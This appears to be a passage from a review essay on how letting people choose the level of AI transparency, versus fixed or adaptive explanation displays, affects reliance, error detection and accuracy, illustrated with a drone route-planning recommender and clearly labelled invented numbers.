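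*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, finds that studies often leave out task difficulty, although it can strongly affect how people use advice. Tatasciore and colleagues did consider task difficulty, and because of it they hesitate to conclude that participants should have chosen high transparency more often.

Another task provides better evidence that people ask for too little explanation. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders using an AI's predictions of who would default. When their bonuses depended on repayment, they sought the predictions but avoided explanations that could reveal that the AI penalised women or non-white borrowers. They avoided explanations less when these were purely financial or when the borrowers' demographics were hidden, which suggests that some people preferred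 not to know about the bias. In a secondary experiment, participants undervalued explanations even when these made their decisions more accurate.

The first result may not apply to the drone operator, who has less reason to avoid an uncomfortable fact about a route. The second is more worrying for user-controlled transparency in general, because it suggests that people can misjudge the value of an explanation even when they have no reason to avoid it.

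### What the pooled analysis adds

Tatasciore and colleagues found in earlier studies that fixed high transparency improved sensitivity. To check whether the new results changed this conclusion, they combined six experiments that used the same or a very similar vehicle task, four from earlier papers and the two new ones. They calculated the difference between fixed high and fixed low transparency in each experiment and gave more weight to the more precise estimates. They also allowed for the true effect to vary between experiments.

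On average, fixed high transparency raised the hit rate and sensitivity, sped up correct decisions, lowered workload and increased trust. It also made people more inclined to agree with the Recommender. It did not significantly change the correct rejection rate.

Sensitivity can rise even if people catch no more errors. Suppose the drone operator at first accepts 64 of 80 good routes (80%) and rejects 14 of 20 bad ones (70%). With more explanation, the operator accepts 72 good routes (90%) but still rejects 14 bad ones. Then d′ rises from 1.37 to 1.81, because the operator now separates good routes from bad ones better overall. Bias also moves further toward agreement, from −0.16 to −0.38. (The numbers are invented.)

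This operator makes better decisions, since rejecting fewer good routes saves time. But the operator still accepts six bad routes, as many as before. A designer who adds transparency mainly to help people catch dangerous advice should look at the correct rejection rate as well as d′, and the pooled analysis offers little evidence that transparency improves that rate.

In a short summary for practitioners, Tatasciore and colleagues write that greater transparency improves accuracy and that letting operators choose the level does not improve accuracy over a fixed setting. The evidence for the first claim comes from the pooled analysis and earlier work, because the two new experiments did not clearly show the effect. The pooled experiments all come from one research group and use one kind of task.

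Other research broadly supports greater transparency. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments, about half of them military. They found a trend toward better situation awareness and performance, without extra workload, when people responded to an agent's proposals or supervised it. The results varied with the task, the agent and how well the display integrated the information. For designers who can't test several arrangements, there is therefore more evidence for a well-designed display that always shows the reasons than for a button that reveals them.

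### Choice has not faced a display that adapts

The experiments by Vered's and Tatasciore's teams compared letting people choose the transparency with fixing it in advance. Neither team tested a display that adapted to the person's workload, trust or performance, so the experiments can't show whether the user or the system is better at varying transparency.

Some other experiments have tested adaptive displays. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) compares showing supporting explanations only when the user's trust in an AI adviser was low, showing them every time, and showing none. When trust was low, people wrongly rejected advice 13 to 31% less often with the adaptive explanations than with none, and their decisions were 10 to 19% more accurate.

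Showing explanations every time was less useful. In one task, it made people with low trust reject more good advice, perhaps because they had seen many misleading explanations and stopped believing them. In two other tasks, it helped when trust was low but not overall, which suggests that people with enough trust relied too much on the explanations.

This result for the adaptive arrangement is better than the one Tatasciore's team found for choice. But none of these three arrangements let users decide what to see, and the tasks and measures differed from those in the vehicle experiments. The adaptive arrangement helped by getting people to accept good advice. An explanation that supports the AI's answer suits that purpose, but it may do little for someone who already trusts the AI too much.

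### A cue for when to look

Tatasciore and colleagues propose testing a display that shows people how difficult each mission is, in the hope that they will choose high transparency when they need it. The software could adjust the difficulty estimate for each person, based on their record of doing similar missions by hand. The drone display might show, for example, "You have misjudged 3 of 10 routes like this one." The operator would still decide whether to open the reasons.

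The proposal addresses a weakness that also affects adaptable automation. Thropp and colleagues found that the control people want may differ from the control they need. In *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026), participants similarly had trouble judging when AI help was worth its cost. The paper recommends that systems help users make this decision, and suggests letting them set conditions for when the AI steps in, based on things they can observe, such as a period of inactivity.

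A difficulty cue will improve people's choices only if it gives them information they don't already have. The students in the first experiment asked more often on missions they rated as hard, so a cue would change little if their ratings were roughly right. It would help most on missions that are harder than they look.

The cue's value for catching errors also depends on where the errors are. Suppose the software gives 50 recommendations, ten of them wrong, and an explanation reveals half of the errors. An operator who opens 20 explanations at random will see four wrong recommendations on average and catch two. If eight of the ten wrong recommendations are on the 20 hardest missions, an operator who follows an accurate difficulty cue will catch four. But if the software's mistakes have nothing to do with difficulty, the cue will do no better than chance at finding them. (All these numbers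 are invented.)

Choosing the transparency level might still help operators direct their attention sensibly, since people can often check easy recommendations without an explanation. It would be less useful for errors that operators can't detect without one, such as a faulty battery reading behind an otherwise simple route.

Building a personal cue would also be harder outside the laboratory. Tatasciore's students did 20 practice missions without the Recommender, and the experimenters knew the right answer to each. A drone operator may seldom plan routes without the software, and nobody may ever find out whether a different route would have been better. An old record would also mislead operators if their skill had changed since, and they might not know it was out of date.
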